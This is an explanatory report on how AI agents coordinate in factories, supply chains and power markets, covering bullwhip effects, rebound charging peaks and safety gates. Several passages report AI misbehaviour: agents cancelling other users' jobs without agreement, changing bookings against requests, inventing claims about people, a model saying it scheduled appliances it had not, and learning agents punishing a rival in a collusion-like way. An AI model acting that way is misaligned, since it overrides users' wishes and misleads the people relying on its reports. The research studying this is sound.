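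Bidding was about as fast as the hierarchy and finished more jobs, but needed nearly three times as many messages. Local autonomy scored very well on lateness and violations, mostly because a factory that finishes half its jobs has fewer jobs that can be late and uses less energy. With Gemini 3 Flash, local autonomy finished nine jobs and broke nearly as many limits as the hierarchy.

A hierarchy is attractive when late work is expensive and someone can step in if the line stops. Central control suits a process that must keep running and stay within its limits, at least while the plant is small enough for one agent to manage. Wang and colleagues found that central control performed worse as the tasks became harder. The agents in these tests had to answer with a single number and no reasoning, a restriction that current models would not normally face. The main results also leave out conventional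 scheduling programs, which many factories already use.

### Bad rules or bad agents?

One can test whether a failure comes from the rules of interaction or from the model by changing each while holding the other fixed. By this test, deadlock comes mainly from the rules, since adding one paragraph of instructions cut the same model's deadlock rate from 90 per cent to zero. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's figures don't fully support their stronger conclusion that the rules, rather than the model's capability, determine whether agents coordinate. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 per cent, a difference too large to be chance. They also tried most of the rule changes on only one model.

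The factory results suggest that strict rules make the choice of model matter less. Under central control, every model finished between 9.4 and 10 jobs, but under local autonomy, Gemini 3 Flash finished 9 and GPT-5.4 about 3. When cells could refuse work, a model that tended to refuse could halt the plant.

How often agents interfere with other users' work depends on both the model and what the software allows. In the computing scenarios, any agent could cancel any job. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank another user's job without agreement, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and GPT and Qwen agents four to seven times per run. An ownership check in the software would prevent this with any model, but it has a drawback, because runs with such interference usually scored higher. The agents that interfered were often making a decision nobody else would make. An operator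 can keep that benefit by giving one agent clear priorities and the power to cancel jobs.

Written rules are weaker than software checks. In 65 to 77 per cent of group bookings, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change to the order that went against the user's request. Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude agents house rules, including one against changing another person's items without permission. The share of bookings with such a change fell from 74 to 58 per cent for Sonnet 5 but stayed at about 73 per cent for Opus 5.

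Invented claims are harder to prevent with rules about access. In more than half of the bookings by Claude teams, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. The exact rate is uncertain because Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were invented, even for teams of Opus 5 agents, and nobody compared its judgements with a human's. It is also unclear whether the claims caused bookings to fail. A hospital could face the same problem if an agent that wants a theatre slot tells the others, without evidence, that a patient is happy to wait. A lock on the calendar would not prevent this, so the scheduling system would have to require the patient's own recorded consent before moving the operation.

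## Why do orders and stocks swing when agents run a supply chain?

Agents can disrupt one another even when there is enough for everyone. Suppose a hospital runs low on gloves and its ordering agent buys a little extra. The wholesaler's agent takes this as a sign of rising demand and orders even more, and the factory's agent schedules an extra shift. A few weeks later all three have full storerooms and stop ordering. A small change in glove use has made the factory work overtime and then stand idle.

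Human planners cause the same swings, and researchers have studied them for decades with a classroom exercise called the Beer Game.

### The Beer Game

In the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, the first three players decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory's player decides how many to brew. Beer arrives three or four weeks later, or later if the supplier has run out. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players are not allowed to talk. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep the four firms' total cost low.

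*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week, then eight from week five. Nothing else changed, yet the factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases before collapsing as stock piled up. The variance of the factory's orders, a measure of how widely they swung, was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. The average team's costs were ten times those produced by a simple ordering rule that Sterman had tuned to the game.

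In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow from the shop back towards the factory. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that parents bought nappies at a steady rate while wholesalers' orders for them fluctuated widely.

### Miscounting, or sensible behaviour?

Sterman traced the swings to beer that players had ordered but not yet received. Their decisions fitted a simple rule:

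order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player counts. A careful player counts all of them, which gives a β of 1, but the average was 0.34. Sterman compares a player with a β of zero to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. A wholesaler that is eight cases short and orders eight extra every week until the first delivery arrives, four weeks later, will have ordered 32 extra cases. Most players blamed the swings on outside events.

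In 1997 the management scholars Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang offered an explanation for these swings that applies even when nobody miscounts. Firms base their forecasts on recent orders, so a brief rise looks like a trend. They order in batches, perhaps to fill a truck. When they expect a shortage, they exaggerate their orders because suppliers often ration goods by order size. They also buy ahead when prices are low. Each habit can make sense for the firm and still distort its supplier's view of demand.

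In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed these causes from the game and told every player how likely each level of demand was. The bullwhip effect remained, partly because players undercounted the goods they had on order. So sharing data and smoothing prices should help, but an agent that undercounts what it has already ordered will still cause swings.

### What a delivery delay does to orders

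The effect of forecasting and delays can be calculated. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, consider a retailer that forecasts demand by averaging the last p weeks. It aims to have enough stock, including goods on order, to cover the L weeks that a delivery takes. Each week it replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in that target, which gives:

order = (1 + L/p) × last week's demand − (L/p) × demand p weeks before that

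If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, squaring the two coefficients and adding them gives the ratio of the variances:

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a delay of two weeks and a four-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If demand is normally 10 and jumps to 14 for one week, the average rises by 1 and the target by 2, so the retailer orders 16. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the retailer orders only 8, although customers went back to buying 10 right after the busy week.

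The formula assumes a fixed delay, a target that the retailer recalculates every week, and free returns of surplus stock. Chen and colleagues report that the returns assumption makes little difference in simulations. The formula gives the exact ratio if the retailer holds no safety stock and a lower bound if it does. A retailer that never changed its target would pass on its customers' demand unchanged.

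When four firms all follow this rule and each sees only its neighbour's orders, their ratios multiply. If all four can see customer demand, only the delays add up, so the factory's ratio is based on a total L of eight weeks.

| Firm | Each sees only its neighbour's orders | All see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.3 | 5 |
| Distributor | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39.1 | 13 |

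Sharing customer demand data cuts the variance at the factory from 39 times that of customer demand to 13 times. Averaging demand over eight weeks instead of four would cut it from the same 39 times to about 7, but every firm would then take longer to notice a lasting change.

### Cheaper on average than students

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in charge of each firm and compared the results with games played by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. In the best setup, where the agents saw current customer demand and had a limited budget, they spent an average of $652 over 20 weeks, 80 per cent less than the student teams' $3,207. All four agents ran on a small Qwen model, though the paper's text and cost table give different versions.

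A few very expensive games raise the students' average, even after Long and colleagues excluded a team that spent $208,920. The AI agents' saving is 62 per cent when compared with the median team, which spent $1,735. The best team spent $696, close to the AI average. Students are also easier to beat than software. Sterman's ordering rule cost a tenth as much as his human teams, and many firms already use ordering programs of that general kind.

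Much as the formula suggests, showing the agents the current week's customer demand cut costs, by 7 to 38 per cent depending on the model. But the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility than with that figure alone.

### Identical games that end differently

Long and colleagues then ran the same game 30 times with the same model, instructions and customer demand. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences between runs also grew from week to week. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip.

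The ordinary bullwhip effect compares a firm's orders in different weeks of one game, while agent bullwhip compares orders in the same week of different games. If q(k, t) is the order of firm k in week t, agent bullwhip occurs when

Var over runs of q(k, t) > Var over runs of q(k − 1, t)

or when a firm's variance over runs rises from one week to the next. A chain that overreacted in exactly the same way every time would have a severe bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip. A manager could at least plan for that.

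Orders still diverged when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the variation came from the agents. If a retailer orders six cases instead of five, its wholesaler has less stock left, which changes the wholesaler's next order and then the distributor's. In a simplified model, Long and colleagues assume that each firm's stock target varies randomly with variance σ². The variance of the factory's orders between runs is then at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), where Γ is the amplification at each firm. If Γ is 2.5, as in the earlier example, that minimum is about 51σ², compared with 2σ² for the retailer.

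A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, and the runs diverged as much as before. They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy, so asking again only repeats mistakes such as overreacting to a backlog. That can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the same mistake every time would make the runs more alike. Close votes may also contribute. If the model answers 8 cases about as often as 20, the most frequent of 100 answers can be 8 in one run and 20 in the next, and every later order will differ.

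### Caps, training and the worst run

A budget cap that limited total spending to twice total customer demand worked better, as did further training on simulated games. The table shows costs over 25 weeks, with 30 runs of each setup.

| Setup | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
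| Qwen | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen with budget cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen with further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap lowered Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent. The larger drop in the worst run makes sense, because a cap only takes effect when an agent starts panic buying. A cap is also easy to add and works with models that the buyer can't retrain.

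Choosing the limit is the hard part. A check on a power command can use the line's physical rating, but stock orders have no equivalent. Long and colleagues knew what customers would buy when they set their cap. If a hospital capped its agent's orders at twice last year's use of a drug, the cap would prevent an excessive order in a normal month but might block a necessary one at the start of an epidemic.

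During training, one model played all four roles in groups of simulated games with random demand. After each group, training made the model more likely to repeat decisions from the cheaper games and less likely to repeat those from the costlier ones. Long and colleagues then tested the model on the usual jump in demand from four cases to eight, with a separate copy at each firm that saw only local information. Adding the cap to the trained model brought little further gain.

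Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs made the chain perform worse than no training. Long and colleagues take this to mean that training needs cost information from the whole chain. However, their best version also scored each decision by the costs of the firm that made it. The main difference seems to be that it trained one shared model across all four roles. That is easy in a simulator but hard to arrange among four real companies, which may not want to share their records.

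### A better agent in the wrong place

In practice a firm can upgrade only its own agent. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested such an upgrade by giving one firm in a chain a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) and the other three an older model from the same developer. They ran each arrangement 32 times.

The bullwhip effect appeared in every combination. When the better agent worked for the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it cut that firm's costs, but the chain's total cost was higher than with four weaker agents. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all their agents undercounted goods on order and focused on their own firm's costs. A better agent that sees only distorted orders may respond to them more forcefully. The better agent did some good at the retailer, where the orders come from real customers.

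Sharing every firm's stock levels and backlogs made orders steadier in all the arrangements. A manufacturer with volatile orders may therefore gain more from seeing its customers' stock than from buying a stronger model.

### When a warning makes things worse

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) adds a port between an overseas factory and an importer, who supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four agents receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30. Any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. Orders take four days to arrive, so only orders the importer places on day 11 or 12 can arrive before a closure.

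A closure would delay about 12 units, so a 50 per cent chance of closure gives an expected shortage of six. A conventional ordering rule did best when only the importer stocked up, and only by half the expected shortage. This lowered the average cost by about 1 per cent. The agents ordered more, and warnings raised average costs in all four AI chains.

| Model at all four firms | Cost in normal weather, compared with the rule | Extra orders, as a multiple of a full expected-shortage buffer | Change in average cost due to warnings |
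|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 0.9 | +3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 1.8 | +4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 3.3 | +7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 2.4 | +16% |

The third column covers cases in which the update pointed towards the port. Joo and colleagues used only ten patterns of customer demand. The two Claude chains had higher costs in all ten, but the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. All the models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more reasoning.

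Even when the port did close, the warning didn't lower the average cost of any AI chain. One reason is that most retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port doesn't supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. When deciding how much to order, Sonnet's agents counted at most 27 per cent of the goods already on order, while the other models' agents counted 47 to 90 per cent. During the closure, Sonnet's importer ordered about two extra units a day, none of which could arrive until the port reopened.

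### Rule-breaking and collusion

In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Software blocks and records any attempt by an agent to order more than 60 units at once (one truckload), spend money it doesn't have or exceed its production capacity. Amar tested three small models, each in six games, and half of the games included a fire at the supplier.

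The software blocked 9 of 864 decisions, eight because the firm couldn't pay for the order and one because the order exceeded a supplier's capacity. No agent tried to order more than a truckload. Customers bought about 12 units per period, so the truck limit still allowed an agent to order nothing in one period and five times the normal amount in the next. An order cap has to be much closer to normal demand to steady a supply chain.

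Amar also looked for collusion, in which firms agree to profit at their customers' expense. The agents could post public messages, and the rules allowed them to share forecasts but banned side payments and agreements that hurt customers. A keyword search found no proposals for side payments, and most messages contained orders, stock levels or forecasts.

This is weak evidence that such agents won't collude. Prices were fixed, the game offered no way to transfer money, and the agents were told that the organiser recorded violations. The search could also have missed a proposal to collude if it was worded unusually. Amar cites earlier experiments in which language models that set prices learned to collude, and plans games with payments and without monitoring.

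Some of the apparent decisions in the first round were software faults. When a call to a model failed, the game recorded an order of zero. This happened in 22 of the 288 calls to one DeepSeek model. A real ordering system could make the same mistake, and the supplier would see an unexplained zero as a collapse in demand. Ordering the firm's recent average amount would usually be a safer default.

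### Are AI agents steadier than people?

A typical AI supply chain was only somewhat steadier than a typical human one, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI agents are much steadier. The variance of their agents' orders averaged between 29 and 58 without shared information, compared with 8,434 and 1,148 for human players at two American universities. This huge gap comes from a few human games that went wildly wrong. The medians were 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the humans. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found something similar when they repeated nine experiments on business decisions with older language models. The models often showed the same biases as people but did not reproduce the spread and extremes of human choices.

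Long and colleagues stress how unreliable their agents were, but costs varied even more among the student teams. The standard deviation of the students' costs over 20 weeks was about 93 per cent of the average, whereas the highest figure for the AI chains in the 25-week games was 52 per cent. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because each student team had different people, while every AI run used the same model. A firm wants to know whether its own planner would make similar decisions under the same conditions, and no human team in these studies played the same game twice.

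The other two studies seem to contradict each other. Joo and colleagues found that in normal weather, AI agents' orders varied less than customer demand at every firm. In Amar's games without a fire, orders varied 7 to 130 times as much as demand. Amar used smaller models, but part of the gap comes from the games themselves, because the same ordering pattern is more variable compared with demand when demand is steadier relative to its average. Two of Amar's models ordered in bursts and placed no order in 39 to 60 per cent of decisions. Suppose an agent orders two periods' worth of stock every other period. In Joo and colleagues' game, it would alternate between 0 and 8 units, for a variance of 16, or 2.4 times that of demand. In Amar's, it would alternate between 0 and 24, for a variance of 144. If customers there were equally likely to buy any whole number of units from 9 to 15, that would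 be 36 times the variance of demand.

Chance also affects the swings. Amar reran six games with GPT-6 Luna, and in one of them the supplier's ratio rose from 8 to 134, even though customer demand was the same and no calls failed. Three demand patterns were too few to tell how a fire affects a particular model.

### What a four-firm game leaves out

These games have one product, one supplier per firm and usually fixed delays. In some ways they are harsher than real logistics. A human planner who gets a strange order can phone the customer, and a firm that has ordered too much may be able to cancel or sell the surplus elsewhere. Many real firms also see their customers' sales data, which Beer Game players normally don't.

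In other ways the games are easier to manage than real supply chains. The factory often has unlimited capacity, and in Joo and colleagues' model the port carries no other firm's cargo. Each supplier also has only one customer, so no firm can inflate its orders to take scarce stock from a rival. Lee and colleagues identified this kind of over-ordering as one of the main causes of the swings. Dozens of hospitals competing for the same drug would have a reason to inflate their orders.

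The swings also don't necessarily cancel out when a supplier has many customers. Chen and colleagues show that if several retailers follow the same ordering rule, the lower bound on the variance of their total orders, relative to total demand, is the same as for one retailer. A shared signal could make the swings larger. If hundreds of firms used the same model and it received a storm warning, they might all stock up on the same morning, much as home batteries on the same tariff might all start charging in the same cheap hour.

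## How can devices that each save money overload a power network?

Home batteries and electric cars can act at the same time without exchanging messages, because they respond to the same price. Suppose electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in the evening and 20 cents at 3 a.m. A controller that moves 10 kilowatt-hours of car charging to 3 a.m. saves its owner one euro. Neighbouring controllers run the same calculation and shift charging to the same hour. This creates a rebound peak, a new peak in demand caused by many devices moving their use to the same cheap hour.

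Local networks are vulnerable to devices switching on together because engineers count on neighbours using power at different times. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German homes behind one transformer, which lowers the voltage for a neighbourhood. Together the homes draw an average of 143 kilowatts in the busiest 1 per cent of hours, Hirth's measure of peak demand. If every home reached its own peak in the same hour, they would draw more than three times as much. If 50 of the homes start charging a car at 11 kilowatts at the same moment, the cars alone add 550 kilowatts, nearly four times the original peak.

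### When charging raises its own price

Almost every simulation of price-driven charging finds a rebound peak. But 34 of the 38 that Hirth reviews fix the electricity price in advance, so charging cannot change it. That assumption is reasonable for one car but less so for the national fleet in Hirth's main case, where half of the homes have such a car and 9.5 million cars could together draw 105 gigawatts.

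Hirth ran the same cars under both assumptions. With the actual German prices of 2025 held fixed, the neighbourhood's peak rose from 143 kilowatts to about 610. When charging could raise the price, the peak rose to about 177 kilowatts. The cars also add 18 per cent to yearly consumption. Compared with a peak that had grown by the same 18 per cent, the increases are 260 per cent with fixed prices and 5 per cent when charging could raise the price.

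A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose electricity in three night hours would cost €40, €46 and €52 per megawatt-hour if no cars were charging, and each extra gigawatt of demand raises the price by €2. The country's cars need 9 gigawatt-hours.

1. If all the cars charge in the first hour, they push its price to €58, which makes it the most expensive of the three.
2. Some owners would then save money by moving to the second hour. As they move, the first hour gets cheaper and the second gets dearer.
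3. The moving stops with 6 gigawatts in the first hour and 3 in the second. All three hours now cost €52, and nobody gains by switching.

Peak charging load has fallen from 9 gigawatts to 6, although every car still minimises its own bill. In Hirth's simulation, flatter prices also reduce the profit from storing cheap power and selling it back later. Each car's charging then depends more on its owner's trips and solar panels, which differ from home to home.

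Car charging can affect a price that customers see the day before because electricity retailers buy power in an auction for the following day. A retailer that expects its customers' cars to charge at three o'clock bids for more power at that hour, which raises the price. A retailer that doesn't expect it has to buy the missing power later, often at a higher price. Hirth assumes that retailers predict customers' response correctly, but cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't.

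### Why peaks return in some streets

The auction sets one price for the whole of Germany, but an overload happens at a single transformer. If half the homes in a wealthy suburb have cars that charge when power is cheap, and few homes elsewhere do, the suburb's charging barely changes the national price. The cheapest hour stays the cheapest, and all the suburb's price-driven cars charge at full power during it.

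Hirth tested this by keeping the cars in the 100 homes and removing those in other neighbourhoods. The table shows the change in the local peak, adjusted for higher consumption in the same way as before.

| Case | Fixed prices | Prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars that cannot feed power back | +119% | −6% |
| Chargers with twice the power | +549% | +8% |
| Cars in only half of the neighbourhoods | +260% | +42% |
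| Cars in only a quarter of the neighbourhoods | +260% | +78% |
| Demand measured in Zurich homes | +344% | +41% |
| German power system of 2035 | +264% | +43% |

The last two rows matter as much as the ones on concentration. Most of Hirth's runs use artificial household demand, and with real data from Zurich the peak grew by 41 per cent instead of 5. More wind and solar power also weakens the feedback, because the price rises less when cars start to charge. The gap between the two columns is large in every row, so assuming a fixed price clearly exaggerates the problem, but the 5 per cent figure is much less certain.

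Three of the four earlier simulations with responsive prices also found new peaks in at least some of their scenarios, though these were lower than the peaks in studies with fixed prices. In one of these, a Dutch simulation, cars that charged in a way that saved money raised the peak on a cable by 47 per cent when there was plenty of wind power, compared with 35 per cent for cars that charged on arrival.

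### What happened in the field

Hirth also lists six studies based on real charging or meter data, and five of them found new peaks.

| Place | Price signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 600 households | Extra charge for heavy use between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. | Charging moved to after 2 a.m. and caused more overloads than it relieved |
| Denmark, metered network load | Hourly market price plus a fixed time-of-day charge | 76% of overloads fell in the cheap night hours |
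| Alberta, Canada, 202 cars | Reward for charging at set off-peak times | Overloads more than doubled |
| Flanders, Belgium, 42,089 meters | Day and night tariff | Lines with high-power car charging peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter |
| UK, 96 households with cars | Lowest price from 11.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m. | A new peak formed at about 1 a.m. |
| Utrecht, Netherlands, public chargers | Hourly market price plus a charge based on transformer load | Time in overload fell from 1.6% to 1.3% |

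The British result comes from *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025), which used real charging records in simulated networks. The night peak in demand exceeded the evening peak once more than about 30 per cent of homes had an electric car.

The Canadian study is the clearest evidence that the tariff caused the new peak, because it is a randomised experiment. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) paid one group of drivers 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during set hours. Real transformers in the area served too few electric cars to show a problem, so the researchers assigned the cars to imaginary transformers in groups of ten. The reward moved charging out of the evening, as intended, but the cars then charged at the same time at night. A transformer can carry up to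 twice its rated load for a short time, but frequent overloads wear it out.

A second group of drivers let an app schedule their charging, as long as the car was ready by its departure time. The app coordinated the cars on each imaginary transformer by staggering their charging, which roughly halved the overloads. Unlike a shared price, it took account of when neighbours were charging. Active users overrode it less than 1 per cent of the time. However, 20 of the 70 cars in this group left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the group with set hours. Software problems, mainly with Teslas, explain some of the withdrawals.

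These field results don't refute Hirth's argument, because in most of the studies the cheap hours were fixed long in advance, so many drivers could charge at once without raising the price. Bailey and colleagues expect hourly market prices to worsen this crowding because fewer hours would be cheap, whereas Hirth expects them to spread the load. Both could be right at different stages. While cars that charge according to price are rare and clustered, the streets that have them face the problem Bailey and colleagues describe. The feedback Hirth describes gets stronger only as the national fleet grows, and only if retailers anticipate it.

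In Utrecht, the company running the public chargers chose when cars charged. It paid a network fee that rose with the load on the local transformer, so it had a reason to avoid charging when the load was high. *Dynamic Grid Tariffs for Electric Vehicle Charging* describes this as the first large-scale real-world test of such a fee. The designers also capped how much charging could use the cheapest rates, to keep a new peak from forming later in the night.

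### How many batteries a street can hold

The same logic applies to home batteries, which are smaller. In *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), half of the same 100 homes have a battery that stores 8 kilowatt-hours and charges at 4 kilowatts. The peak rises by 83 per cent with fixed prices but falls by 6 per cent with responsive prices. All 18 earlier battery simulations that Hirth reviewed ignored this price feedback.

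A third paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (Hirth, 2026), replaces the simulation with a formula. If prices are fixed, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour:

new peak = other demand in that hour + number of batteries × power of each

In the German case this is 78 + 50 × 4 = 278 kilowatts, well above the 169 kilowatts of the busiest hour without batteries. Twenty-three batteries are enough to exceed that earlier peak.

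If prices respond, what matters is the shape of the night-time dip in national demand, after subtracting wind and solar power. Suppose that this demand falls by r gigawatts an hour to its lowest point and then rises at the same rate. The batteries fill the dip from the bottom until the price, and therefore demand, is level. The filled part is a triangle with depth D and width 2D/r, so its area is D²/r. This area must equal E, the energy that all the country's batteries take in, which gives:

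D = √(rE)

On the most demanding night in the data, r was 3.9 gigawatts an hour. With E at 76 gigawatt-hours, the batteries fill the dip to a depth of about 17 gigawatts, or 91 kilowatts per neighbourhood if shared equally among 190,000 neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood's other demand at that hour is 68 kilowatts, so its total is 159 kilowatts, just under the old record. The full simulation gives 163 kilowatts.

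The second formula leaves out each battery's power because only the amount of stored energy matters when charging spreads over the whole dip. A faster charger makes the rebound peak worse only when the price is fixed. The spread-out charging is equivalent to about four and a half hours at a steady rate, so each battery adds 1.8 kilowatts to the peak instead of 4. If one street kept adding batteries while the rest of the country added none, its demand would exceed its previous peak at 57 batteries.

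Full-power charging still returns under tariffs with preset cheap hours, because the first formula then applies. In a British trial with 708 home-battery and solar installations, average imports peaked at 2 a.m., when the cheapest period began, and this peak was about 40 per cent higher than the earlier evening one. Full-power charging can also return when the street is cloudy but the rest of the country is sunny. The national price is then low at noon, and the 50 batteries could draw 200 kilowatts from a network with room for only about 110.

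When several hours cost the same, owners of identical batteries have no reason to choose one over another, so the price doesn't spread the batteries' use across those hours. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, all the batteries move to it. Once retailers expect that, the hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries all move away again. The town's two agents similarly kept overcorrecting the load on the same line. Hirth's simulations avoid the problem by calculating the balanced outcome directly and assuming that households follow it.

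### A language model in every home

Many people don't want to program a timer to charge their car. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents that take requests in everyday language, such as having the car ready before work. The agent could look up half-hourly prices and the weather, search for cheap periods, and set start times for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger in a simulated home.

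Across 12 ordinary days of real British prices, four of the five models scheduled all three appliances in every run, and the fifth did so in 97 per cent of runs. An optimisation program confirmed that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheapest possible schedule every time. These results depended on a structured format for the agent's commands. When the software had to extract commands from ordinary text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only half of its runs. It often told the user that it had scheduled an appliance when it had issued no command.

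The agents were less reliable when saving money conflicted with a limit. In one test, the three appliances were not allowed to draw more than 9 kilowatts in total. The car charger uses 7.4 and the washing machine 2, so running both at once breaks the limit. GPT-4o-mini did this in every run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude also had the best overall record, staying within the limits in 92 per cent of the tests. But in a case with no time to spare, both Claude and Gemini stated the 6.30 a.m. deadline correctly and then started the appliance half an hour too late. Some of these models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

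Better models would not remove the risk of a rebound peak, and could increase it. For a given appliance and list of prices, there is often just one cheapest start time. Two homes with the same appliances and prices would have started them at equally cheap, and usually identical, times, even if one used OpenAI's model and the other Google's. Fifty of these car chargers starting together would add 370 kilowatts of demand. Jonah and colleagues recommend an independent check of each schedule before it takes effect, but a check of one home at a time would approve all fifty schedules.

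Default settings could also make homes draw power at the same time. If several start times are equally cheap and a popular app always picks the earliest, its users' devices will all start together. Simulations have already shown this effect with simpler software. In a South Australian simulation, 1,000 cars reached a combined peak of 3,688 kilowatts when timers started charging at the beginning of the cheap period, compared with 871 kilowatts under a flat tariff. In an American simulation, charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the peak in a residential network by 20 per cent, while a random delay lowered it by 5 per cent.

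LLM agents might do the same across a neighbourhood, but this is still a prediction. Jonah and colleagues simulated a single household, so their results don't measure how often many agents would pick the same half-hour. Plain-language requests might spread demand, if one family wants quiet after ten o'clock and another needs the car at five. To test this, researchers could give a hundred agents different families' requests and the same price list, then add up the load at the transformer.

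### Traders that follow one another

Software increasingly helps to set the wholesale price that cars and batteries respond to, by bidding on behalf of power plants and traders. Herding among cars is limited because they charge less when the price rises, but herding among traders that buy whatever is going up reinforces itself, because each purchase attracts more.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe such a case in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, written for Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. In their scenario, several trading agents treat a minor piece of news, such as a favourable weather forecast, as a reason to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other agents that follow price trends buy too. Trade publications then report the rise, and agents that scan the news treat the reports as a new signal. The price no longer reflects the cost of generating power, until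 a surprise, such as a power plant failure, or a wave of selling brings it down abruptly.

Darius and colleagues did not simulate this scenario. They cite evidence of herding in energy markets during financial crises and pandemics, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that AI agents would behave this way. They also acknowledge that real trading agents may have rules for getting out in time. A bubble in any one hour's power also cannot last long, because a contract for power at six o'clock ends at six o'clock, and a trader with no customers has to sell before then or pay to settle the difference.

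### High prices without an agreement

The second danger in the Fraunhofer scenario is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement. One company's agent raises its price slightly. A rival's agent can earn more by following than by undercutting, so it raises its price too. The first agent's increase has then raised its earnings, so it keeps the higher price. Darius and colleagues add that the risk grows if competitors buy their bidding software from the same supplier, because the software's shared pricing rules could coordinate them.

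Suppose two power plants each produce electricity at €20 per megawatt-hour and sell 100 megawatt-hours an hour at €30, for an hourly profit of €1,000 each. If one cuts its price to €29 and sells 160 megawatt-hours, it earns €1,440 that hour. But if its rival then drops to €22 and the first plant has to match it, each earns only €200 an hour. After three hours, the plant that first cut its price has made €1,840, instead of the €3,000 it would have made if both had stayed at €30. An agent that remembers this outcome has a reason not to undercut its rival again.

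*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether agents can learn this by themselves. Four reinforcement-learning agents each ran a generator in a small simulated network and submitted bids in 100,000 rounds. They saw their own sales and profits and the price at each point in the network, but not one another's bids, and nobody told them to cooperate. Across 18 combinations of demand, costs and network limits, prices rose furthest above the competitive level when power lines had limited capacity.

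High prices alone don't prove collusion. When the power line into an area is full, a generator inside that area can charge more simply because nobody else can deliver power there. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three suspicious cases and ran three tests on each.

The first test forced one agent to compete aggressively. In two cases, its rivals punished it by lowering their bids, which cut its profit, and later returned to their old prices. The second test retrained the agents with almost no memory and little concern for future profit. In those two cases the punishment disappeared but bids stayed high, so the layout of the network must explain part of the price. In the third test, each agent in turn switched to whatever bid earned the most at the time. In the same two cases, this raised profits at first but then generally left the agents worse off than before.

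The remaining case had high prices but failed all three tests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its prices to the full power lines. A regulator who looked only at prices could not have told this case from the other two.

The experiment shows that learning agents can develop behaviour consistent with tacit collusion in a simulated power market. It doesn't show how common this would be, because the researchers picked the cases where they most expected it, and demand never changed within a case. During training, the part of each agent that evaluated its bids could also use information about the whole market, which real competitors should not have, although the agents bid separately afterwards. The experiment did not include LLM agents.

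## What can stop an unsafe action before it takes effect?

An agent's decision based on a misread chart, or on a price that its neighbours are also following, does no harm until it reaches a breaker, a battery or a booking system. A safety gate is a check outside the agents that must approve an action before it takes effect. In power systems, the gate usually uses a network twin, a computer model of the real network, to predict what the action would do.

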